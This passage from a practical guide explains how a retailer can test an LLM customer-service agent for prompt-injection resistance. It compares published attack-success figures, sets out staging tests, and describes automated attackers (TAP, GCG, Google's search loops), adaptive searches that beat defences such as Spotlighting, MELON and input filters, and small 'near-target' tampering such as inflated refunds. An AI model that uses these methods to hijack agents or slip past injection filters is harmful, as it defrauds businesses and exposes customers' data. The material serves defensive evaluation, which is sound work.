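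The Arena's ranking is also becoming outdated, since its 13 models date from 2025. When the researchers reran the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The retailer therefore needs results for the exact version it plans to rent.

### Customers who argue for money

The Arena tested only indirect injection, but the retailer also expects customers to try to talk the agent into a refund. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested this kind of direct attack with 100 scripts for ten customer services, including an airline, a hotel, a bank and a shopping hotline. In each script, an attacker tries to obtain concessions that the service's rules forbid. Five models answered each script, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored every answer from 0 to 5. A score of at least 4 counted as a success for the attacker.

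The attacks succeeded about 56% of the time on the airline, 28% on the hotel, between 13% and 17% on the shopping hotline, and about 2% on a second-hand marketplace. With an average of ten scripts per service, a few unusually good or bad ones could change a service's ranking, so the retailer can't conclude from these results that shops are four times safer than airlines.

The differences between models are more useful for drawing up a shortlist. After adjusting for the service and the judge, Zhang estimates attack success rates of 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 did clearly worse than GPT-4o, an older model from the same developer. It also did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although in the Arena GPT-5 was among the more robust models and Gemini came last. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-5 and Gemini overlap,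 so the reversal may be due to chance. A good result against planted text is still no evidence that a model will resist a persuasive customer.

Zhang's agents had no tools, and only their first reply counted. The benchmark therefore best fits the retailer's scenario of an embarrassing promise, where the reply alone does the damage, as in the Air Canada case. It fits refund fraud less well. The real success rate could be lower because the retailer's payment system might reject a refund that the model had approved, or higher because a real customer can keep arguing after the first refusal. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2, the jailbreak success rate rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations.

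Other reasons to treat Zhang's percentages as rough are that the work is a single-author preprint and that two of the tested models graded the answers, including their own. Zhang recommends checking automatic judges against a sample graded by people.

### Figures in developers' system cards

Developers usually publish a system card with each model they release, describing the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. These cards have the newest figures, but the developer chooses which tests to include. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include benchmarks that Gray Swan built from successful attacks in its competitions.

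| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards around the model | Attacker's success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | None added | 0.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | None added | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | Whatever the public service includes | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | Not stated | 27.0% | OpenAI |
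| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | None added | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | Injection detectors | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 10 | None added | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | Anthropic |
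| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 10 | Detectors and a filter on actions | 0% | Anthropic |

In the Gray Swan rows, the percentage is the chance that at least one of the allowed attempts succeeds. The Claude Opus 5 figures are for its "extended thinking" setting, in which the model reasons before it answers.

The first two rows describe the same model on the same test, and the rate is ten times higher with 15 attempts than with one, so a percentage without the number of attempts is almost useless to a buyer. The strength of the attacks also matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan benchmark, made up of very strong attacks. Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. The same model's 0.5% in the Arena is an average that includes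 every participant's weak and half-finished attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in one card and 27.0% in the other. OpenAI's set includes attacks from a later round, and the configurations may also have differed. The retailer therefore cannot conclude from Astra's 8.5% and Claude Opus 5's 2.0% that Claude Opus 5 is four times as resistant. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's in the same card, while Claude Opus 5's is a tenth. This suggests that Claude Opus 5 is more resistant, but a buyer choosing between them would want a test that included both.

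Rankings can also reverse from one test to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own success rates for indirect attacks on three variants of GPT-5.6, which were 3.77% for Sol (the most capable), 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, reported in Anthropic's card, the order is reversed, with success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A retailer that chose Luna to save money and had read only OpenAI's test would think it was getting the most resistant of the three.

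Anthropic's models show a similar reversal. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded less often against Mythos 5 than against Sonnet 5 (2.6% versus 5.9% within 15 attempts). But in the browsing test without safeguards, they succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 0.93% on Sonnet 5.

Results can also depend on a model's settings. Without added safeguards, extended thinking lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browsing test. The retailer may turn this setting off in its customer-service agent so that customers get faster answers. It then needs the figures for that configuration, because it can't infer them from the figures with extended thinking on.

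### What the zeros and the near-zeros mean

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the 0% in the last row of the table, which was measured with two safeguards on. One checks incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Without them, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Mythos 5 also scored 0% with the safeguards on, so readers who compare only those figures will miss the large difference between the two models.

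Anthropic ran the browsing test in Claude Cowork, one of its own products. A retailer that rents the model and builds its own agent may not get the same safeguards, so it should ask the supplier which ones are included and then look up the figure for that configuration.

The uneven pattern from the Arena also appears in the results for Claude Opus 5. In a test with 14 scenarios in which the model operated a screen, 0.54% of attack attempts succeeded, almost the same as the 0.56% for coding. The roughly 45 successes in coding were spread over 13 scenarios, while the 15 or so in the screen test all came from one. About 7.5% of attempts succeeded in that scenario, so the average would understate the success rate by a factor of 14 for a buyer who cared about it.

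Tests that a developer runs on its own model may also overstate the model's resistance. OpenAI attacks its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red and uses the same approach to train them. In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks on Astra succeeded 0.21% of the time and direct ones 0.01%. At 0.21%, an attacker making fifteen independent attempts would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The scenarios differ, so the gap does not prove that Astra has learned to resist one particular attacker better than others, but it is a good reason to give more weight to outside tests. Outside tests are not wholly independent of training either, because Gray Swan shares competition attacks with the developers to help them improve their models.

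Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company reopened its Arena on 20 October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios appear each week until 2 November, so any ranking of the models before then is provisional. The models on the public platform now have their guardrails on, whereas the earlier competition had filters switched off, so a lower attack success rate this time would not by itself mean that the models had improved.

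### From a shortlist to the retailer's own agent

The retailer starts with models that it can afford and that answer customers well enough. For the review and email scenarios, it looks up results for indirect attacks on tool-using agents. For promises and refunds, it looks up results for direct attacks in conversation. It compares models only within the same test and notes the version, number of attempts and safeguards beside each figure. The retailer drops any model that does far worse than the others in the relevant tests, unless the supplier can explain why. The difference between 2.0% and 2.6% is too small to decide between two models, so the retailer can choose on price or speed.

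Large differences between models on a similar task are the results most likely to carry over to the retailer's agent. The classes of attack carry over too, especially those that beat the strongest models, and the retailer's testers can adapt them to its tools and documents. The percentages do not carry over, because no published test includes the retailer's system prompt, its tools or the way its software inserts reviews into the text, and each of these could make an attack easier or harder.

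For customer records, the retailer can accept success in at most 0.01% of campaigns. The lowest success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark is 2.0%, 200 times higher. The benchmark uses selected attacks by people who knew a great deal about their targets, so a real campaign against the retailer might succeed much less often. But no published result comes close to demonstrating a rate of 0.01%. Even the browsing test with no successes had only 1,290 attempts, too few to establish a rate that low. The retailer will therefore have to narrow the order-lookup key even if it chooses the most resistant model.

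Astra's 0.01% figure is for attacks that try to override an operator's instructions, so it doesn't cover false claims in the refund scenario. The retailer's rules allow refunds for damaged goods, and a model that follows them perfectly can still refund a customer who sends a photo of somebody else's cracked kettle. How often that happens depends on what the agent checks before it issues a refund, so the retailer has to test it on its own system.

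## Designing and running attack tests on the whole agent

In an attack test on the whole agent, testers send attacks through the routes open to outsiders, let the model and the software around it respond as they would in production, and check whether the harmful outcome happened. The retailer has two models left on its shortlist and ten scenarios from its risk assessment. Before testing, it writes down for each scenario where the attack enters, what the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as success. If the testers settled these points during testing, it would be unclear which attacker the measured rate describes.

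### A staging copy with production permissions

The tests run on a staging copy, a second installation of the agent that customers cannot reach. It has the same model version, system prompt, tools and chat server as the real one. The copy must include the server because that is where Kaya and colleagues found some of the worst flaws in chatbot plugins.

The copy also needs the same permissions. In production, the retailer's order-lookup key opens every customer's record. If the staging key opened only the tester's own record, an attack on the customer database could never succeed, and the retailer would wrongly conclude that the agent had resisted it. If IT narrows the production key before release, it has to narrow the staging key as well and repeat the tests.

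IT fills the database that the key opens with several thousand made-up customers and orders, and connects the refund tool to a dummy payment ledger. Outgoing emails go to an inbox that only the testers can read, so a successful phishing attack reaches nobody else. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), an industry body's review of an attack-testing tool, describes a similar set-up, with a secure container that simulates production services and access keys stored outside the test scripts.

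After every attempt, software restores the copy to its starting state. Otherwise, a refund paid in one attempt could make the same order ineligible in the next, and a poisoned review would keep influencing unrelated attempts.

### Planted secrets and test accounts

The testers need to see at once whether an attack worked. Google plants fictitious private details in its test conversations for this purpose. The retailer gives each made-up customer a street name that exists nowhere else, and a program searches every reply and outgoing email for those names. This search would miss an address that the agent spelled backwards or split between two messages, so the program also flags any lookup of a record that does not belong to the customer in the chat.

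Test accounts serve the same purpose for refunds. One account lists a kettle that arrived cracked last week and qualifies for a refund, and another lists a two-year-old kettle that does not. If the ledger shows a refund for the old kettle, the attack succeeded, whatever the agent wrote in the chat.

AgentDojo, a test environment that researchers use for attacks on agents, simulates office work, banking, travel booking and team messaging, and offers more than 900 combinations of an ordinary task and a malicious one. After each run, it checks the state of the environment, for instance whether money has left an account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares these checks with using a language model to judge the agent's response. In attacks against GPT-5, only 29% of the successes that the judge reported were real.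 The retailer therefore uses the ledger and the outgoing mail wherever it can, but it still needs a judge for the embarrassing promise, which leaves no trace in either.

### What the attacker knows

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. An attacker with full access can read the model's internal parameters, one with partial access sees the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and one with the least access sees only the finished text. The retailer's customers have the least access. Hofer and colleagues distinguish level of access from whether the attacker knows exactly what the agent will be doing when it reads his text or has to write something that works in many situations.

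The dishonest customer in the refund scenario knows his own order, the published returns policy and everything the agent has told him. The stranger who plants a review doesn't know who will ask about the kettle or what else will be in the conversation, but he can practise by opening his own chat, asking about the kettle and watching what the agent does with his review. Testers playing the stranger are therefore allowed to read the agent's replies in their own chats but not in the victim's.

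It is less obvious how much testers should know about the agent's defences. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of every defence. Real attackers won't have those details, which is an argument for withholding them from testers, but one of the group's experiments suggests that secrecy may offer little protection. It tested MELON, a defence against indirect injection that runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent repeats a tool call, MELON flags that call as caused by planted text. An automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

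The retailer gives half its testers the system prompt and a list of the controls, and the other half only what a customer can see. If the informed testers succeed much more often, the agent's resistance depends on keeping that information secret, and a leak or a former employee could reveal it.

### The attempt budget

The budget sets how many attempts each simulated attacker gets, how long a conversation may last and how much computing time an automated attacker may use. For the refund scenario, the retailer allows 15 conversations of up to 20 messages each, which is about what a determined customer could manage in an evening.

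A customer can open a new chat after each refusal, remembering what the agent said last time, but the agent does not recognise him. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tests this situation in 21 scenarios. An attacking model reads the agent's earlier answers and changes its approach, while the agent treats each message as a fresh interaction. The attack success rate was between 0% and 1% when only the attacker's first turn was counted. A test that ended there would have given the agents a nearly perfect result without trying an adaptive attack.

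Finding an attack and measuring how often it works are separate activities that need separate budgets. Suppose a tester rewords an attack 200 times and it works only on the last attempt. Recording one success in one attempt would leave out the 199 failures, while recording one in 200 would understate the danger of the final wording, which may work half the time. Hofer and colleagues ran four independent searches for each attack, then tried every finished text six times against the target. The retailer does the same and logs the search attempts separately from the measurements.

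### The attack-free run

Before attacking the agent, the testers run the same conversations without the attack. If the agent refunds the two-year-old kettle when an ordinary customer politely asks, it has a fault that no attack caused. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the same error is absent from an attack-free run. Because a model's output can vary between runs, the retailer repeats the attack-free conversations as often as the attacked ones and compares the error rates.

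The attack-free run also shows whether the agent reads the place where the attack would be. The agent may answer a question about the kettle from the product page without opening the reviews, and any attack planted in them would then fail only because the model never saw it. Gong and colleagues exclude such cases from their rates. The retailer also excludes them, but records how often they occur because they affect the real risk. If the agent opens the reviews in 40% of chats about the kettle, and 5% of the attacks it reads succeed, then 2% of all chats about the kettle end in harm.

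Testers also check whether the agent can carry out the harmful action at all. AgentDojo tests whether an agent can complete each malicious task when the user openly asks for it. The retailer's testers instruct the agent, through the staging copy's system prompt, to email a planted address to an outside account. If nothing arrives, the email tool is probably broken, and zero successful attacks in the review scenario would not show that the agent resists them.

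### The record of each attempt

For each attempt, the software saves the full text the model received on every run, including fetched documents, along with the model version, settings and token count. It also saves every tool call with its exact arguments, the result and whether the other system carried out the request.

The last item separates what the model tried to do from what happened. If the model requests a refund of 400 euros and the payment system rejects it for exceeding the limit, the attack has succeeded against the model but failed against the agent. The retailer needs both counts because the first shows how often only the payment limit prevented the refund, and someone may later raise that limit.

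The logs contain attacks that work on an agent the retailer is about to release, so the retailer should at least restrict who can open them, even though they hold no real customers' data. Testers at the Cloud Security Alliance encrypted the database that held their prompts and responses.

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

Running a fixed list of known attacks is the way to test the staging copy that takes the least effort. The retailer can repeat the list overnight whenever the supplier changes the model and see whether the agent has become less resistant. But the attacks on the list were found on earlier systems, and the people who build defences often have access to the same examples.

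Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested whether defences that do well against a fixed list of attacks also withstand attacks tailored to them. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two of these were Spotlighting, which uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two, but an automated search that revised its attacks raised the rates above 95%. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search also got past three filters that scan the input for attacks more than 90% of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

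These results show that a defence can stop most attacks on a fixed list and still offer almost no resistance to an attacker who adapts. They do not give the rate a retailer should expect, because the researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and chose, for each defence, the method they thought most likely to beat it. They also warn against comparing the defences, because the tests differed. A customer who wants 40 euros for an old kettle will not train a model to write his messages, so a fixed list with some human variations may give a better estimate of his success rate than 95%. A criminal group that wants the whole customer database could afford such methods, so the retailer should use the results of adaptive attacks to estimate that risk.

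### How Google's automated attacker works

In Google's automated method, each test conversation ends with the user asking the agent to summarise her latest email. A program writes the text of that email, and the agent processes it. The program then receives a score for how close the attack came to working, revises the text and tries again. The score makes the search more efficient than a pass-or-fail result would, because it distinguishes failed texts that need only a small change from hopeless ones.

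Google uses three versions of the cycle. In Actor Critic, an attacking model writes the email, receives the probability that the attack will succeed, and rewrites the email until it works. Beam Search starts with a direct request for the private details and adds random tokens to the end, keeping only those that raise the probability of success, until the agent complies. The third version adapts a published method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which searches for attacks in ordinary language using only the agent's written output.

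The first two versions need the probabilities, so a retailer whose supplier returns only text could not run them. It could run TAP, where another language model supplies the score. In Hofer and colleagues' variant, the scoring model rates how willing the agent seemed to follow the attacker, on a scale from 1 to 10. The search runs for up to five rounds. In each round, it keeps the eight most promising texts and has the attacking model write three revisions of each.

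Like Google, the retailer measures finished attacks on many different conversations. It lets the automated attacker practise on some of its test conversations and keeps the rest for this measurement.

### The study of automated attacks on AgentDojo

Hofer and colleagues tested such methods on agents with tools. They paired five ordinary tasks with four malicious ones in each of AgentDojo's four domains, for 80 pairs in total. They compared TAP with GCG, a method that reads the model's internal parameters to decide which tokens to change. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time and GCG about 24%, although TAP had far less access to the model. TAP was also faster, with an average search time of 0.6 hours against 1.5 for GCG.

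Against GPT-5, the best attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. With TAP, texts that the attacking model wrote for one specific task succeeded 4.5% of the time, and in about 14% of the pairs they worked at least once in four searches. Texts that it wrote to work across many tasks had almost the same success rate, 4.7%, but worked at least once in 30% of the pairs. The retailer should therefore report how many of its test conversations an attack broke at least once, alongside the average success rate.

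The result also depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. When GPT-5 wrote them, the texts meant for many tasks had a 4.7% success rate against GPT-5. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, with everything else unchanged, the rate was 0.4%. A retailer that chose the smaller model to save money would have underestimated its agent's vulnerability more than tenfold. Attacking models can also refuse to write attacks. Before the researchers changed its instructions, 37% of GPT-5-mini's failed searches ended with an empty text, and in some other attempts it told the target that the text was an attack.

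A weak attacker can thus produce the same low attack success rate as a resistant agent. The retailer can check whether its automated attacker is too weak by running it on a small open model first. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the retailer's agent is not evidence that the agent is resistant.

Practising only on the small model would not work either. Fewer than 2% of the texts that GCG used successfully against Qwen3-4B also worked on GPT-5. TAP's general texts never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel tasks, which the researchers had kept out of the search. The automated attacker therefore has to be run against the retailer's agent, using conversations like those its customers have. Running four searches for each of 20 test conversations in the review scenario would take 48 hours of machine time at the speed Hofer and colleagues recorded.

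Both studies used AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues reported attack success rates above 90%, while Hofer and colleagues reported less than 5% against GPT-5. The target models, search programs and computing budgets all differed, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the gap. A supplier who says it tested an agent with adaptive attacks could have run a test like either of these, so it should be able to say which model wrote the attacks and how long the search ran.

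### What human testers add

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The retailer will have perhaps three testers for two weeks, not several hundred people, but the result still suggests that an automated search with no successes is not enough evidence that an agent resists attack. Google also has specialised human teams attack its Workspace products.

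People are also better placed to notice an attack route that nobody listed. An automated attacker pursues the goal it was given through the entry point it was connected to. A tester who works on the returns desk may know that customers sometimes ask for a refund to a different card, and try that as an attack.

| Method | What it finds | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Known weaknesses, and known attacks that start to work after an update | Little, since software repeats it unattended | Rewordings, and attacks that fit this agent's tools and rules |
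| Automated adaptive attacker | Wordings that work on this agent, and how reliably they work | Hours of machine time per search, and a strong attacking model | Goals that nobody set, and attacks the attacking model cannot or will not write |
| Human testers | New routes, abuse of business rules, persuasion over a long conversation | Days of skilled work for each scenario | Rare successes that only thousands of repetitions would reveal |

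The retailer runs the fixed list on both shortlisted models first, because a model that fails it needs no further testing. It then uses the automated attacker on the review and email scenarios, and assigns the human testers to refunds and anything the inventory may have missed. When a tester finds an attack, the automated attacker can start its search from that text, and the retailer adds the best results to the fixed list for the next model update.

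Several open-source tools can do parts of this work. Microsoft's PyRIT sends prepared or automatically revised attacks to a model over one or many turns, scores the responses and stores the exchange. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it has no official library of attacks and does not run an agent's tools or check the agent's permissions, so the retailer's own software would have to record the tool calls. Promptfoo also runs attack tests, including multi-turn ones. AgentDojo provides simulated workplaces and checks their final state, and a team with programming skills can extend it, as Hofer and colleagues did.

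### Attacks that change one detail

A test with thousands of well-made attacks can still miss a weakness if they all aim at the same few outcomes. The attacks in many benchmarks try to make the agent abandon its task and do something unrelated. Gong and colleagues suspected that a model might learn to reject such obvious departures but accept a small change to its current task, and they built NTBench (Near-Target Benchmark) to test this.

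Each NTBench attack starts from a correct answer to a task. A language model proposes altered versions of that answer, each with an instruction that asks for the change. Automated checks discard altered answers that are still correct, and human reviewers audit a sample of the rest. The instruction goes into a document or tool result that the agent reads during the task. In one banking task, the user asks for a recurring payment of 50. The conventional attack tells the agent to change the user's password, while one NTBench attack tells it to move the payment by a day and another tells it to raise the amount to 51.

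The table shows the share of AgentDojo cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for four of the study's seven models. "Incorrect" means an error in the task, such as the wrong date. "Harmful" covers outcomes that break a policy on harm, including the payment of 51.

| Model | Unrelated action | Incorrect | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
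| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

Gong and colleagues wrote the attacks beforehand and did not adapt them to any model, so neither a better search nor extra attempts can explain the increase. Special training did not prevent the increase. On text-only tasks, at least one of three attempts against a version of MetaSecAlign succeeded in 3.2% of cases with the unrelated attacks and in 36.7% with the incorrect ones.

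Part of the increase may come from the scoring. An unrelated attack on AgentDojo counts only if the environment has changed in the way the attacker wanted, while most of the near-target attacks count as soon as the agent makes the matching tool call. The "incorrect" column also includes errors that would cost nobody any money. The "harmful" column is more relevant to a retailer worried about payments, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate there rises only from 2.3% to 5.7%. Judging by the steps between the published rates, each of these figures covers roughly 130 to 140 cases, so the rise is from about three successes to about eight. An increase that small could be chance for a single model, but the rate rose for all seven.

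The other studies found something similar from the attacker's side. Hofer and colleagues report that texts claiming special authority mostly failed against GPT-5, and that the successful ones fit into the user's task. One attack that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Gong and colleagues add that they haven't shown near-target attacks to be better at reaching a goal the attacker has already chosen; delaying a payment by a day, for example, doesn't help someone who wants the customer database.

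### A wrong refund amount

The refund scenario has the gap that NTBench exposes. The retailer defined the harmful outcome as a refund on an order that does not qualify. That definition does not cover a case where a customer's 45-euro kettle really did arrive cracked, so the order qualifies, but her email with the photo also contains an instruction about the refund amount.

| Step | Attack-free run | Run with the altered email |
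|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Kettle, 45 euros, delivered last week | Kettle, 45 euros, delivered last week |
| Email search | Photo and description of the damage | The same, with an instruction about the amount |
| Refund | 45 euros | 54 euros |
| Reply | Confirms the refund | Confirms the refund |

The order qualifies for a refund, so the original check would not count the attack as a success. The testers have to compare the amount in the tool call with the price in the order. They add a scenario for overpaid refunds, with its own threshold. If the retailer expects 10,000 attempts a year, each overpaying by an average of 9 euros if it succeeds, and will tolerate a loss of 1,800 euros, at most 1,800 / (10,000 × 9) = 2% of attempts may succeed.

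Testers can build more tests of this kind from the attack-free runs, because each successful run contains a correct answer. They look for single changes to those answers that would harm the retailer or a customer. If an order contains a 45-euro kettle and a 120-euro mixer and only the kettle is broken, the agent could refund the mixer instead, and a payment system that only compared the refund with the order total would allow it. The agent could also send a refund to the wrong card. An otherwise accurate reply about returns can give the customer 60 days when the policy allows 30, and the retailer may then have to honour it, as Air Canada did.

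## Scoring the tests and stating the uncertainty

The retailer now has thousands of logged attempts and must turn them into rates it can compare with its thresholds. Some attempts may have the wrong score. Even with perfect scoring, the attempts are only a sample of what attackers could try, so each rate needs an uncertainty range.

### Programs and models as judges

A program that checks the payment ledger gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it only finds what it was written to look for. A language model acting as judge can read a whole conversation and recognise a promise that the agent could have worded in many ways, but it can also misread the conversation.

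In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored the same test runs with both a program and a language model. Their benchmark has 40 computing tasks, such as fixing a bug, and 56 attacks hidden in the files and other material that an agent reads while working. They collected 26,220 attack runs on 19 models without added defences. After each run, the program checked for concrete traces of the attack, such as a stolen file or an altered credential, and GPT-4o-mini judged the record of what the agent had done. On average, GPT-4o-mini counted 19.6% of the attacks as successful and the program counted 15.4%.

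Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success. The model judge was told to count any attack that influenced the agent's actions or decisions, while the program counted only attacks that produced a finished result. Across the full collection, which includes runs with defences, their verdicts differed on about 11% of runs. In three quarters of those, only the model judge reported a success. The researchers read 50 of the disagreements and found that the agent had usually started to follow the attack without completing it. Where only the program reported a success, the agent had typically used an ordinary command that happened to match the traces.

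The retailer will see the same split. If the agent agrees to refund a two-year-old kettle but never calls the refund tool, the ledger shows no refund, though a model judge may record a successful attack. The attempt does not count towards the refund threshold because no money has left the company, but it does count in the embarrassing-promise scenario.

The program counted more successes than the judge for GPT-5.4 (19.6% against 12.6%) but fewer than half as many for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo (7.5% against 16.8%), so the retailer can't convert one score into the other by subtracting four points.

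The lowest rate from the model judge was 3.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending cap had cut that model's runs short. An agent that stops early may not reach the attack or have time to carry it out. If the retailer's staging copy has a time limit that production lacks, the testers should report the interrupted runs separately. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts hit the limit and 8 of the others succeed. The rate among completed runs is 1%, and counting the interrupted runs as failed attacks would lower it to 0.8%. But if production has the same limit, the interruption is part of the agent's defence and those runs belong in the total.

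### Measuring the judge's errors

Nguyen and colleagues also had three people label 219 runs without seeing any judge's verdict. GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 runs that people labelled as successful attacks and wrongly flagged 13 of the 151 in which the attack had failed. A majority vote of three models from different developers found 95% of the successes, and 93% of its flags were correct. The researchers had deliberately included many runs on which the three models disagreed, so GPT-4o-mini's error rates may be different on the whole benchmark.

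The single judge was also inconsistent. When the researchers used it to score 388 runs a second time, it gave the same verdict only 90% of the time. It was also 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards models from its own developer, which is a reason for the retailer to choose a judge from a different company than the agent's model.

Two figures describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it flags, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it leaves unflagged. The retailer estimates both by having people label a sample of its own test conversations, called a calibration set, and comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts.

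### Correcting the observed rate

The judge's flags include the successes it catches and the failed attacks it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

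In the promise scenario, the retailer's judge flags 40 of 1,000 attempts, or 4%. If its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 98%, the true rate is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.88, or about 2.3%. So about 23 attempts really succeeded, and the judge flagged about 20 of them. The other 20 or so flags are false alarms, about 2% of the 977 failed attempts.

When successful attacks are rare, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate can flag as many failed attacks as successful ones. This helps explain why only 29% of the successes that a judge reported against GPT-5 in the AgentDojo study were real. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low success rates and understates high ones. For this judge, false alarms and missed successes cancel out at a true rate of 16.7%, far above what the retailer could accept. Its specificity is 98%, so it would flag an average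 of 2% of attempts on an agent that never failed, and its raw score could hardly ever show that a rate was below 1%.

The uncertainty in the corrected figure depends heavily on how precisely the retailer knows the judge's specificity. Suppose people labelled 100 successful and 100 failed attacks, and the judge classified 90 of the successes and 98 of the failures correctly. The method of Lee and colleagues, which includes the uncertainty from the calibration set, gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 5.2%. With 2,000 labelled failures and the same specificity, the interval narrows to 0.9% to 4.0%. Labelling more successes would hardly help, because at low rates most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then putting most of the remaining effort into whichever type of case adds more uncertainty.

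With only 40 flags, the retailer can have people read them all. If they confirm 20, the false alarms have been removed and the estimate needs correcting only for the successes the judge missed. The estimate is then 2.0% / 0.9, or about 2.2%, with an interval of roughly 1.4% to 3.4% if the sensitivity really is 90%. Reading the 40 flagged conversations improves the estimate more than thousands of extra labels would. People still have to check a sample of unflagged conversations for the kinds of success that the judge tends to miss.

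This formula cannot correct for a weak judge. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. As that divisor shrinks, any calibration error has a larger effect on the estimate. An error of one percentage point in specificity moves the retailer's estimate by about one point when the divisor is 0.88, but would move it by about five if the divisor were 0.2.

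### A rate and its confidence interval

The refund scenario does not need this correction, because the ledger shows whether money was paid. Its uncertainty comes from sampling. If k of n attempts succeed, the observed rate is k/n. The true rate is the share that would succeed if the testers kept drawing attempts in the same way indefinitely. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of such tests.

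Suppose 8 of 1,000 refund attempts succeed. The observed rate of 0.8% is below the 1% threshold, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.6%, so the retailer has not shown that its agent passes. This interval comes from the Wilson method, which Nguyen and colleagues also use. In one of their smaller samples, 7 of 25 replayed attacks succeeded (28%), with an interval from 14% to 48%.

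The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, works badly for small samples and rare events. If no attack succeeds, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the testers had proved the agent invulnerable. *Position* (2025), a paper on statistics in language-model testing, advises against such formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### No successes in n attempts

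If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. With any higher rate, the testers would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

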